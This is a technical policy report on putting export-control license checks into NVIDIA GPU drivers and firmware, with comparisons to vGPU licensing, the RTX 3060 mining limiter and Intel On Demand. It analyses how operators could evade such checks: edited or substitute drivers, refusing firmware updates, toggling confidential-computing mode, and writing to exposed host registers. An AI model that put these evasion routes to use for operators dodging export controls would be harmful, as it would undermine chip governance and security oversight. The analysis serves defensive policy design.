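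This leverage works well on companies that need more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs. After delivery, an operator who doesn't plan to order more GPUs has less reason to keep the promise, and the GPUs will work whether or not they report.

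The requirement has even less effect on someone who buys smuggled GPUs from a middleman. The best chance of catching the smuggling comes earlier, if the GPUs stop reporting from a neocloud that had enrolled them and someone promptly asks where they are.

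## Checks in the host's kernel driver

An operator can leave a user-space agent off a server without affecting the GPUs, but the GPUs can't do useful work without a kernel driver. If the manufacturer put a license check in the driver code that starts the GPU, every server running that driver would have to pass it. However, an operator might be able to avoid the check by running a version of the driver that isn't the manufacturer's.

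### How the driver starts a GPU

On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the Linux kernel documentation describes this start-up sequence:

1. The driver waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first piece of firmware, its signature and some settings.
3. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the firmware, which then verifies and starts the GSP's resource-management firmware.
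4. The FSP replies that the start-up has succeeded or failed.

The GPU still needs the driver after that. Gu and colleagues intercepted the requests the driver sends to the GSP and decoded 1,588 types of command.

A license check would fit naturally before the second step. Without a valid license, the driver would not send the message, and the GPU would stay idle. This check would bind any operator who uses the driver as NVIDIA supplies it.

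However, the message carries a signature only for the firmware. The FSP can use it to check whether NVIDIA made the firmware, but can't check whether NVIDIA made the driver that sent the message. Another driver that sends the same message can start the GPU without checking for a license.

An operator who goes back to a kernel driver from before the check has to use an older CUDA driver too, and can't use GPUs that came out later. When NVIDIA first published its kernel modules, it warned that all parts of the driver software must come from the same release. Editing the current driver avoids these limits, but the operator has to repeat the edit for each new release.

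### Substitute drivers

NVIDIA published its first open-source GPU kernel modules in May 2022. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Armstrong (2024) announced that they would become the default in most installations. The user-space software is the same whether the kernel modules are open or proprietary, so CUDA programs should run unchanged on an edited driver.

NVIDIA could stop publishing the source, or keep the part with the check closed. The nvdriver project suggests that this would delay a substitute driver but not prevent one. QuixiAI, a small open-source AI group, released the first version on November 29, 2026. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that nvdriver's developers used AI to help reverse-engineer NVIDIA's driver, or work out what its compiled code does without the source. nvdriver replaces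 NVIDIA's main kernel module and runs existing CUDA programs unmodified. Its stated purpose is to remove NVIDIA's software restrictions.

So far, nvdriver has worked reliably only on the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. InsiderLLM's code review, *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, found that the developers had tested the other GPU families only in an emulator. Early users reported that several newer cards failed to start. But NVIDIA's open modules don't support the V100, so nvdriver does work on a card whose NVIDIA driver is closed.

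Linux also has two open drivers of its own, Nouveau and its planned successor, Nova. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* reported in June 2026 that Nouveau already supported Hopper and Blackwell, while work on Nova continued. NVIDIA's engineers write much of Nova, so it isn't independent of the company. *gpu* (Hubbard, 2026), a set of changes to Nova proposed by one of those engineers, listed data-center GPUs as work still to do. By March, Hubbard had started a Blackwell workstation card with the driver. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* reported further changes for Hopper and Blackwell in code meant for Linux 7.3.

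A driver may also be able to start a GPU without getting useful work from it. Nouveau and Nova belong to a separate set of open graphics software and don't run NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which most AI programs depend on.

| Driver | Runs existing CUDA programs | State on data-center GPUs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's open modules, edited by the operator | Yes | Same coverage as NVIDIA's own release |
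| nvdriver | Yes | Proven on the V100 only |
| Nouveau | No | Supports Hopper and Blackwell |
| Nova | No | In development |

For someone with a thousand H100s, the practical substitute today is an edited copy of NVIDIA's own driver. The other projects are more useful as evidence of what would happen if NVIDIA closed its source again. Newer GPUs may make a substitute easier to write, because on Hopper and Blackwell a single message to the FSP replaces the several stages of start-up code that a driver had to manage on Ampere.

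### Rules that admit only signed drivers

Linux can refuse to load any driver or other kernel module that lacks a trusted signature, and Windows has a similar rule. This protects the owner from an intruder who tries to install malicious code in the kernel.

The owner also decides which driver signatures the kernel accepts. On an ordinary Linux server, an administrator can add a new key to the trusted list or turn off the signature requirement. An edited GPU driver signed with the operator's own key then loads like any other.

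A server manufacturer could remove this choice by building machines that start only an approved operating system, as some phone makers do. The operator could then move the GPUs to servers without this restriction, because the GPU's start-up sequence doesn't depend on the host's signing rules.

### NVIDIA's vGPU licenses

NVIDIA already sells software that slows down a GPU when the customer has no license. The software, called vGPU, divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a license.

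NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* explains that the check runs inside the virtual machine. The customer installs NVIDIA's driver there, along with a file that identifies the license server. When the machine boots, an NVIDIA service borrows a license over the network and returns it when the machine shuts down. NVIDIA can run the server in the cloud, or the customer can host it.

An unlicensed machine starts at full speed. In version 16 of the software, which the guide covers, CUDA programs slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours. NVIDIA's *Licensing* gives the current rules for the version that companies use for AI:

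| Situation | Period at full speed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never obtained a license | 20 minutes | Compute performance falls to an idle level |
| A licensed machine loses contact with the license server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades until the machine regains a license |

Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid license. This is a commercial version of the dead man's switch that Petrie proposes for AI chips, and it also allows several days for a network failure. With the default settings, blocking the network doesn't defeat it for long. But a customer who hosts the license server can change the seven-day period, so a regulator who copied the design would have to keep control of that setting.

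The design doesn't protect against a different driver. InsiderLLM lists vGPU license checks among the restrictions that nvdriver removes.

NVIDIA doesn't enforce every license in software, either. For some uses, including ordinary PC applications on a server without virtual machines, the guide says that only the license agreement applies. In these cases no machine borrows a license, but NVIDIA's status command still lists the product as licensed, so an auditor can't tell from that output whether the customer has paid.

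vGPU licensing shows that a driver-level check can stop useful computation, allow for lost connections and restore service promptly, and that businesses will buy a product that works this way. It is weaker evidence that such a check would stop determined operators, because vGPU customers want NVIDIA's updates and support and would save only a license fee by cheating. They can also lawfully avoid the check by running CUDA on an undivided GPU, which doesn't need to contact a license server. An export rule would have to cover that ordinary use as well.

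### The 2021 mining limiter

In February 2021, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its products. To make the card less attractive to miners, NVIDIA added a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum.

Nvidia said the limiter didn't depend on the driver alone. Its head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's firmware), as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, adds that the system relied on signature checks for both the BIOS and the driver. Miners couldn't avoid the limiter by going back to an older driver, because every release that supported the card had included it.

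In March, NVIDIA released a driver that left out part of the limiter. Version 470.05, meant for developers and people testing early versions of Windows, let the card mine at full speed in some configurations. NVIDIA said it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver.

Smith explains that withdrawing the driver couldn't undo the damage because people who had already downloaded it could pass on copies. Cards would still accept those copies, which carried NVIDIA's genuine signature and had no expiry date. The harm was limited because this version ran only on Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux, and because another check, on the width of the card's PCIe connection, still worked. Separately, bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) relayed a report that a modified driver and BIOS could defeat the limiter.

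The chip and the BIOS may well have taken part in the handshake, but the card could still mine at full speed when the driver left out its part. This suggests that the driver had to impose the limit. If the card had been slow at mining by default until the driver passed a check, the same mistake would have left it slow. A governance check that depends on several components should likewise restrict the GPU by default, so that a missing component stops it.

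The signature failed for a different reason. It showed that NVIDIA had made the driver, but not that the driver contained the limiter. Signed firmware has the same weakness. A manufacturer may publish hundreds of releases over a chip's lifetime, and one faulty release is enough to defeat the check if chips continue to accept it. An expiry date, or a way to make the cards reject that version, would have limited the damage here.

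NVIDIA's current data-center GPUs can't rely on a driver signature check, because the company invites customers to build the driver themselves.

### A measured driver in a confidential virtual machine

An edited driver can be hard for a remote auditor to detect, because the auditor usually gets information about a GPU through the driver. A confidential virtual machine can get round this problem, because the kernel driver runs inside the virtual machine and the host's CPU signs the attestation report on the virtual machine's software.

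To cover the driver, the measurements must continue past the first stage of start-up. The virtual machine can record a hash of its operating system and of each kernel module before loading it. Or a regulator could supply a fixed disk image that includes the driver and refuses to load any other driver. The rule about signed drivers then becomes much more useful, because the operator can't change it without changing the image's measurement.

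The GPU's own attestation report probably wouldn't reveal that an operator had edited the driver. The measurements that Gu and colleagues found in it cover components of the GPU, such as its firmware and configuration. The report also identifies the driver version, which the verifier uses to look up the expected values, but an operator can edit a driver without changing its version number. A regulator therefore needs the CPU's report on the virtual machine as well as the GPU's report.

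Anyone who receives both reports and knows the expected values can detect a changed driver. That could be a regulator, a cloud customer or a company whose AI model runs on the server. Confidential-computing mode works only with NVIDIA's open modules, so an outside reviewer can read the source code, build the driver and confirm that the approved measurement belongs to a version that contains the check.

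This evidence depends on the CPU's protections. Gu and colleagues cite a series of security flaws that AMD and Intel have had to fix with updates to their technologies for confidential virtual machines. A verifier should therefore reject reports from CPUs that lack those updates.

Detection has consequences only if the person who receives the report can withhold something, such as the key to an encrypted AI model. An American developer that rents GPUs abroad to run its model could refuse to release the key unless both reports show a driver that contains a location check, which would make the check effectively binding for that job.

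The check doesn't bind operators who train their own models. In the verification process that Gu and colleagues describe, the user of the virtual machine decides whether to put the GPU into its ready state after the checks succeed, and these operators are themselves the users.

The operator can also avoid the confidential virtual machine by turning off confidential-computing mode. This mode is a setting stored on the GPU's board, and a change takes effect at the GPU's next reset. In ordinary mode, the operator can run an edited driver that nobody outside has measured, and the regulator would see only that the reports had stopped.

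An operator could alternate between approved and unmeasured work on the same GPU. If it ran the approved virtual machine for 18 hours a day, all the reports from those hours would be accurate, but the GPU would be free for other work during the remaining six. More frequent reports would show the gap more precisely but wouldn't stop the unmeasured work.

To prevent this, the GPU would have to block any attempt to leave confidential-computing mode, and it would have to stay disabled until an outside verifier had approved the driver's measurement. The code that enforces these rules would have to run on the GPU itself, because the operator could replace a driver that enforced them with one that didn't.

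## Checks in signed firmware on the GPU

A check in the GPU's signed firmware would remain even if the operator replaced the driver or the whole operating system. The operator would still have some influence, because the host's driver delivers the largest piece of that firmware.

### How each piece of firmware verifies the next

The kernel driver starts a Hopper or Blackwell GPU with a single message to the FSP. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation describe what happens around that message in enough detail to show where an operator could interfere:

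1. Before the driver loads, the FSP's read-only code verifies the rest of the FSP's own firmware. On boards with a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that chip verifies it too.
2. The driver puts two pieces of GSP firmware in ordinary host memory: the first mutable code (FMC), which is the GSP's start-up program, and the resource manager.
3. The driver's message gives the FSP the FMC's address, a hash of the FMC, a public key and a signature.
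4. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies the signature and starts the FMC.
5. The FMC copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.

The FSP copies the code before verifying it. If it verified the code in host memory first, the operator could swap the file before the FSP copied it. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) adds that the hardware then prevents anyone from modifying the firmware until the next reset.

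In step 3, the host sends the FSP the signature and the public key for verifying it in the same message. If the FSP accepted any key, an operator could write new firmware, sign it with a new key and send both. Nertney states that the GPU runs only NVIDIA's firmware, so the FSP must have some way to recognize NVIDIA's key. Chips often do this by keeping a hash of the right key in permanent memory, but the kernel documentation doesn't explain NVIDIA's method.

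The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, needs more stages to reach the same point. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a program in the card's flash memory that runs after each reset and verifies the firmware of several other microcontrollers. The driver later finds this program in the flash and runs it again to set aside a protected region of memory. SEC2 then verifies and runs another program, the Booter, which loads the resource manager. To run the same license check on A100s and H100s, a manufacturer would have to add it to two different start-up sequences or put it in the resource manager, which both generations have.

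NVIDIA added these protections over several generations. According to Nertney, the V100 could authenticate its start-up firmware. The T4 encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to study for flaws, Ampere servers added the separate security chip, and Hopper added confidential computing. A regulator who wants to cover older chips would therefore have fewer of these protections to use.

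### Firmware on the card and firmware from the host

The GSP's firmware is too big to store in the card's flash memory. NVIDIA's (2022) product brief for the PCIe version of the H100 lists 8 megabits (one megabyte) of flash for the card's own start-up firmware. Corbet (2023), in *A Nouveau graphics driver update*, reported that GSP firmware files were 20 to 30 megabytes each and that every device needed two. The driver therefore delivers the GSP's firmware again each time the GPU starts.

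A manufacturer could put a check in either place, with different results:

| | Firmware in the card's flash | Firmware that comes with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The card's start-up firmware | The GSP's resource manager |
| When the GPU gets it | It is on the card when the power comes on | The driver hands it over at each start |
| Adding a check to GPUs already in use | The owner has to rewrite the flash on every card | The owner installs a new driver release |
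| Moving the card to another server | The check goes with the card | The check is present only if the other server's driver release includes it |

A firmware check that ships with the driver is easy to distribute, because customers would receive it when they update the driver to get the latest CUDA features. Rollback protection would then have to stop operators from going back to an earlier release.

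An operator may also be able to change settings stored on the card without touching the firmware. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP provides an interface for reading and modifying settings such as error correction and confidential-computing mode. A manufacturer that made the license check one of these settings would have to stop operators from switching it off, even though they legitimately change the others.

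Loading firmware from the host is safe only if the chip verifies it. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, also contain a microcontroller whose firmware comes from the host's disk. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack from earlier research that worked because these GPUs ran the firmware without verifying a signature. Anyone who controlled the operating system's kernel could replace the firmware, then read protected data or alter an AI model's results.

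A license check in that firmware would be about as easy to remove as one in the driver, even though it would run inside the GPU. To fix this, Hasan proposes having the device's most privileged software verify the firmware, reject old versions and lock the memory that holds it, but has tested this only in emulation.

### The FSP, the GSP and SEC2 as homes for a check

NVIDIA has published little about how the three main microcontrollers on its GPUs divide their work, but findings by Gu and colleagues suggest that the microcontrollers suit different parts of a license check.

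| Processor | Advantage | Main difficulty | Not publicly documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | Runs first and can refuse to start the GSP | A test at start-up doesn't affect a GPU that is already running | Whether it can measure use or stop the compute cores later |
| GSP | Manages the GPU's resources for as long as the GPU runs | Its firmware is large and changes often | Whether it has a reliable meter that the operator can't reset |
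| SEC2 | Verifies commands and data in confidential-computing mode | The operator can turn that mode off | Its exact part in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |

The FSP is the natural place to check for a license when the GPU powers on. If there were no license, the FSP could block the FMC from starting, and no driver could start the GSP instead. But a server can run for months without a restart, so a license that expired on the second day would have no effect until the next restart. The FSP still responds to queries about the GPU's settings after start-up, so it may be able to repeat the check.

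The GSP is better placed to enforce a quota because it runs throughout the session. It could refuse to allocate memory or open a new channel for commands. It would also have to close existing channels, because the user-mode driver can keep submitting work through them. The GSP exchanges messages only with the operator's kernel driver, so that driver would have to deliver each license. This does no harm if the GSP verifies the regulator's signature on the license.

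NVIDIA already uses the GSP to keep some of its own code out of the operator's reach. According to *nouveau*, a set of conference slides by the Red Hat engineer Airlie, NVIDIA moved its "secrets" into the GSP, which allowed it to publish the source code of the remaining kernel driver. The firmware's size is a disadvantage, though, because a license check would share the GSP with tens of megabytes of other code, and a flaw in any of it might let an attacker disable the check.

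SEC2 can verify that nobody has altered a command before the GPU executes it. It can also trigger a reset that deletes the session's keys and wipes the GPU's memory. Both functions would help enforce a license, but Gu and colleagues describe them as part of confidential computing. A training job run without confidential computing apparently doesn't need SEC2's approval, so an operator could avoid the check by leaving that mode off.

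The sources also conflict over which processor does what. In NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access the key that identifies the chip, but the chip's identity certificate corresponds to read-only code in the GSP. The kernel documentation describes Hopper and Blackwell starting up without SEC2, whereas Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that Blackwell can also start the GSP through SEC2. They point out that this doesn't matter to a tenant, who has to trust all these processors anyway. A regulator, however, needs to know which processor can keep the GPU from working.

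A manufacturer could have the FSP start only GSP firmware that contains the check, and have the GSP meter the GPU's use and halt the GPU. Outsiders can't tell whether this would be reliable, because the firmware is closed and NVIDIA hasn't documented the connections between the processors. Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the manufacturer test any such design, and that a bug bounty reward people who report flaws privately.

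### Petrie's offline license

Petrie's 2024 design describes what the check would do. It needs only security features that many AI chips share, so it doesn't specify a manufacturer or a processor within the chip. It builds on earlier proposals, including CNAS's suggestion to use firmware updates to put an early form of operating license on exported chips. CNAS saw this as an extra precaution for exports already going ahead to places with a high risk of smuggling.

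The regulator issues each license for one chip. After secure boot, the firmware applies four tests:

| Part of the license | Test | What the test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | It matches the ID built into this chip | Using one license on thousands of chips |
| License number | It is higher than any number this chip has used | Using the same license again |
| Allowance of clock cycles | It is a reasonable number, so not negative, for example | Errors in the meter |
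| Signature | It matches the license's contents and the regulator's public key | Forging or editing a license |

If an operator replaced the regulator's public key in the firmware, the manufacturer's signature would become invalid and the chip would not start. The manufacturer's signature therefore protects the check, which uses the regulator's signature to verify the license.

When the firmware finds a valid license, it permanently records the license number before it adds the allowance to the meter. If it added the allowance first, an operator who cut the power between the two steps might get the allowance without using up the license. When the meter runs out, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another unused license in the chip's local memory.

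The chip doesn't need a network connection. The owner of a server that is never online could email the chip IDs to the regulator and load the licenses by hand. Storing several licenses in advance would also prevent an interruption each time one ran out.

However, an operator could stockpile licenses and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. This limits the stockpile, but any license the operator already holds remains valid.

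The check doesn't test where the chip is. An owner might have to state the chip's location when applying for a license, and the regulator could refuse to renew the licenses of chips that inspectors couldn't find. A smuggled chip would then stop working once it had used up the licenses that came with it. With Fleet Intelligence, a failed inspection has no direct effect on the missing chips.

Petrie would have a regulator decide which licenses to approve, because chip manufacturers might approve too many to avoid bad publicity. The manufacturer's servers could still distribute licenses that the regulator had signed. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, because anyone who stole a single regulator's private key could otherwise license any chip.

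Petrie considers two hardware features essential: firmware verification with rollback protection, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker can't easily modify. A chip without such memory could request a new license every time it starts. From NVIDIA's description of the H100's rollback protection, Petrie infers that the chip has both features, since the chip must record the oldest acceptable firmware version somewhere. Whether the memory also has room for licenses is unknown.

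Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. These estimates are rough, because Petrie had no access to the chips' internal designs. Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter, because it wouldn't have to recognize what kind of program was running.

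### How many licenses a chip can record

A license for N clock cycles lasts N/f seconds on a chip running at f cycles a second. At the assumed 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second), Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 6.8 days.

The exact time depends on the clock speed. NVIDIA lists a base speed of 1.125 GHz and a boost speed of 1.755 GHz for the H100 PCIe card, so the same license would last 10.3 days at base speed and 6.6 days at boost speed. Running the chip slower gives the operator no extra computing, since the number of cycles is the same.

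The chip also has to keep a record of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the operator could save a copy of the record, use a license, and then restore the copy to use the license again. Signing the record in firmware would not prevent this, because the old copy would still have a valid signature.

Petrie therefore prefers electronic fuses, elements inside the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Chips already use them for rollback protection. Their number is fixed at manufacture, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be unused.

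Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and each license uses one. With licenses of 10¹⁵ cycles, the chip could run for about 680 days in total, less than two years. To keep it running continuously for a period T with B fuses, each license has to allow at least

N = Tf / B

cycles. For five years and 100 fuses, that is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, or 18 days of use per license. The result changes a lot with the number of fuses:

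| Spare fuses | Total running time with licenses of 10¹⁵ cycles | Cycles per license for a five-year life | Duration of each license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 136 days | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 91 days |
| 100 | 681 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days |
| 500 | 9.3 years | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 days |

Longer licenses use fewer fuses but weaken the regulator's control. If someone smuggled a chip with 20 spare fuses just after it started a new license, the chip could run for three months even if the regulator refused every further request.

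The regulator would also have to number each chip's licenses in sequence. If the chip records the highest number by changing one fuse per step, a jump from license 3 to license 50 would use up 47 fuses.

Restarts may be a bigger problem than running time. In Petrie's basic design, the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers off, so the next start uses another license and fuse. A server that powered down once a week would exhaust 100 fuses in 100 weeks, however many cycles each license allowed. Those fuses would last five years only if the chip powered off no more than about once every 18 days on average.

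Saving the remaining allowance would avoid this waste, but the chip would need secure memory it could rewrite many times. The other solution is to use no fuses and have the chip request a license tied to a new random number at each start, as in Petrie's off-switch design. The operator couldn't stockpile licenses for requests the chip hadn't made yet, but every restart would need a new license from the regulator.

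### Nouveau and NVIDIA's signed firmware

Petrie's design hasn't been tested in practice, but NVIDIA's signed firmware has already restricted people with full control of the host. Nouveau, the older of the two open Linux drivers for NVIDIA GPUs, began in 2007 as a reverse-engineering project. In 2014, with the second version of the Maxwell generation, NVIDIA began to require signed firmware. Nouveau's developers then couldn't write firmware that the new cards would accept, even though they could still write any driver they liked.

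NVIDIA gave Nouveau's developers signed firmware for some functions. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*, they had 3D games running within a day of receiving the Maxwell files. But NVIDIA didn't supply the firmware for the power-management microcontroller, which Nouveau needed to raise the clock speed properly, so Maxwell and Pascal cards stayed at their startup speed, which was usually very low.

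This lasted for years, and Airlie lists it among the reasons the project stagnated, since faster code was hard to justify on cards that ran slowly anyway. NVIDIA solved the problem by moving much of the driver's work into the GSP and allowing Linux distributions to ship the GSP's firmware. By December 2023, Corbet reported, Nouveau could use this firmware to run newer GPUs at full speed.

According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, the GSP first appeared in the RTX 20 series, so the new firmware was irrelevant to anyone with an earlier card.

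Nouveau's experience supports two parts of the case for firmware. The developers controlled the host, knew the hardware well and had years to work on it, but they didn't gain control of the signed firmware. Unlike the cards with NVIDIA's mining limiter, these cards were also slow by default, and only the missing firmware could reliably speed them up.

Nouveau later gained support for the GSP, but like NVIDIA's own driver, it can only start the GSP with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. If that firmware contained a license check, replacing NVIDIA's driver with Nouveau wouldn't remove it.

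However, Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* describes changes to Nouveau that let users manually raise the clock speed of some Maxwell cards without the signed firmware. The changes were suitable only where the GPU didn't control its own fans, such as in laptops. Evidently, the host could still reach the clock controls on these cards, but controlling the fans required the firmware. A license check that works by slowing the GPU would therefore have to block every other route to the clock controls.

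Nouveau's developers and users also had less reason to break the signature check than GPU operators would have under an export rule. Airlie counted only one full-time developer, and few people had a strong reason to attack the check because users who wanted full speed could install NVIDIA's free proprietary driver. An operator with thousands of idle data-center GPUs would have far more money at stake and no such alternative.

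### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand, a commercial licensing system, divided the work in a similar way. Customers could buy a Xeon server processor and pay later to activate features already in the silicon, such as circuits for faster encryption and data transfer. The processor itself checked whether a license was valid.

Documentation from Intel (2022) shows that each license contained its own ID, the ID of one processor, a list of features and a type, either one-time or metered. Activating a feature took four steps, as Box (2022), in *platform/x86*, explains in a description of the Linux driver:

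1. The administrator gave the driver a certificate with the key for verifying licenses, and the driver passed it to the processor.
2. The administrator gave the driver a license, which the driver also passed on.
3. The processor verified the license with the key and updated its configuration.
4. The administrator switched the machine off and on again, and the feature became available.

The driver only carried messages. An administrator who edited it could stop a license from reaching the processor, but couldn't make the processor accept a forged one. Deleting the driver wouldn't have turned on the features either, because they stayed off until the processor approved a license.

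The processor also recorded how long it had been on and how much each licensed feature had run, by default in seconds. Anyone could ask it to sign a hash of this record. The recipient could then hash the record delivered by the host and check that the two hashes matched. This gave Intel evidence of how much the customer had used each feature.

Intel's system addressed some problems that a GPU license would also have. The processor counted failed attempts to install a license and limited how many could occur between power cycles, which would slow down anyone trying to guess a valid one. It also reported when the memory holding its licenses had reached 50%, 75% and 90% of its update limit, which was evidently higher than a handful of fuses would allow.

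Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel discontinued the product, archiving the software in November 2025 and removing most of the documentation from its website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits in processors they had already bought, and it's unclear whether many used the system.

On Demand is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can put license checks and usage meters inside a server processor, but weaker evidence that they would survive a serious attack. An unlicensed Xeon still worked as an ordinary processor and lacked only some extra features that customers could pay for. A license on an AI chip would control the chip's main function, so operators would gain much more by breaking it, and honest operators would lose much more if it malfunctioned.

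## How an operator could avoid or defeat a firmware check

Signed firmware blocked Nouveau's developers for years, but there were few of them and they had little to gain. An operator with thousands of idle GPUs could spend much more on getting around a firmware check. The cheapest ways to do so don't involve breaking a signature.

How much an operator would spend depends on how well the method scales. Suppose a bypass costs F to develop and c to apply to each chip. An operator has n chips, and each is worth V more if it can run without a license. The bypass pays if

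F/n + c < V

The fixed cost, F, matters little to a large operator. A $10 million research project adds only $1,000 per chip when spread across 10,000 chips. The cost per chip, c, doesn't shrink with scale, so a good defense forces the attacker to repeat difficult work on every chip.

| Route | What the operator needs | Making it work once | Repeating it on thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the update | Chips that still have the old firmware | Free | Free |
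| Interfering from the host | Administrator rights and an exposed control | Engineering time | Almost free |
| Using a flaw in the firmware or the signature check | Administrator rights and a suitable flaw | Expert research, unless somebody has published the flaw | Almost free until the chips have a fix |
| Using a stolen signing key | A thief or insider at the manufacturer or regulator | Probably very difficult | Almost free |
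| Attacking the hardware | Possession, tools and skilled staff | From under $1,000 to the cost of a full laboratory | Work on every chip, unless one machine yields a secret that works elsewhere |

### Refusing the update

The owner of a GPU that is already in a data center can avoid the check by never installing the firmware release that contains it. The older firmware has a valid NVIDIA signature, so the chip keeps working with it and the matching driver. The owner misses later features and security fixes, and eventually can't use new versions of CUDA, but a company whose training software already works might accept this for years.

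Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to old firmware, but it doesn't make anyone move forward. Each release has a version number v, and the chip keeps a permanent record of the minimum version m that it will accept. It starts a release only if the signature is valid and

v ≥ m

Suppose version 7 is the last release without the check and version 8 is the first with it. On a chip already in use, the protection works like this:

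1. The owner installs version 8. The chip verifies the signature and starts the new firmware.
2. The owner raises the chip's minimum from 7 to 8, which changes fuses that can't change back.
3. If the owner later reinstalls version 7, its signature is still valid, but the chip rejects it because 7 is less than 8.

If an owner never installs version 8, the chip's minimum firmware version stays at 7, so the chip can run version 7 indefinitely. For new chips, Petrie recommends raising the minimum in the factory. For chips already in use, Petrie wants attestation to confirm that the minimum has been raised, because an owner who only installed version 8 could return to version 7 after an inspection. If a chip's attestation report doesn't include the minimum version, the manufacturer would have to add it.

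Key revocation has the same limitation. A chip can hold several of the manufacturer's public keys and permanently mark any it should no longer trust. It then rejects every release signed with the corresponding private key, whatever the version number. But the revocation has to reach the chip, and an owner who refuses updates can refuse that too.

NVIDIA's product brief for one model of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as features of the separate security chip on the board. That chip authenticates the firmware in the card's own memory. The GSP firmware comes from the host, so the brief doesn't show that an H100 would reject an old release of it. A manufacturer who put the check in the GSP firmware would need a minimum version for those files as well.

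According to the Linux kernel documentation, the start-up program for Ampere GPUs comes with several signatures and a field for signature versions. This might allow the same program to start on chips with different minimum versions, but the documentation doesn't explain how a chip uses the field.

The chip can't force its owner to install an update, so someone else has to penalize owners who refuse. Petrie suggests voiding the warranty, which matters to an operator whose GPUs fail regularly, but only until the warranty would have expired. Another penalty Petrie suggests, losing the Bureau of Industry and Security's "presumption of approval" for later purchases, is probably a stronger threat.

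Export-license terms work best on chips that haven't been exported yet, because the manufacturer can install the firmware and raise the minimum version before shipping them. For chips already abroad, the terms for the next shipment could require attestation reports from the chips in the previous one. An operator who wanted more chips would then have to update the old ones.

These levers don't reach people with smuggled chips. For them, an update could make the remaining old chips more valuable, since only those chips would run without a license.

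A regulator also needs the manufacturer to produce the update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that accelerator designs are generally proprietary and that secure boot accepts only signed firmware, so changes would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer.

Future chips could be designed to stop working if their owners refuse firmware updates. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a secure processor that blocks the AI chip unless it receives an update regularly, perhaps every three months. To prevent abuse, several authorized parties would have to sign each update, and owners might be able to return to a permanently approved set of basic rules. The scheme works only if the requirement is in the chip's firmware from the start, because the owner of a chip already in use,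 such as an H100, can refuse the update that would add it.

### Interfering from the host

A firmware check relies on more than its own code, so an operator might be able to defeat it without altering the firmware. For example, the check might keep its usage meter in one register and halt the GPU by writing to another. If the host could also write to those registers, the operator could reset the meter or cancel the halt.

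NVIDIA has had to fix a similar weakness. Aqua Security's *CVE-2017-0352* (2017) describes a flaw in the GPU firmware's access control that could let the CPU reach sensitive control registers. The flaw affected all versions of NVIDIA's display driver at the time.

The register scan of an H100 by Gu and colleagues gives some idea of what the host can see in each mode:

| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential-computing mode |
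|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The change comes from a hardware firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 Decoupler. In confidential-computing mode, it hides most control registers by returning zero. The 1,042 places that still returned a value may include registers that the host needs to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't published what all of them do.

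The scan only read registers, so the percentages don't show how many the host can change. A temperature register might return a value but ignore writes. A control register might return zero when read but still respond to a write. Gu and colleagues point out that a zero could also mean no register exists at that address.

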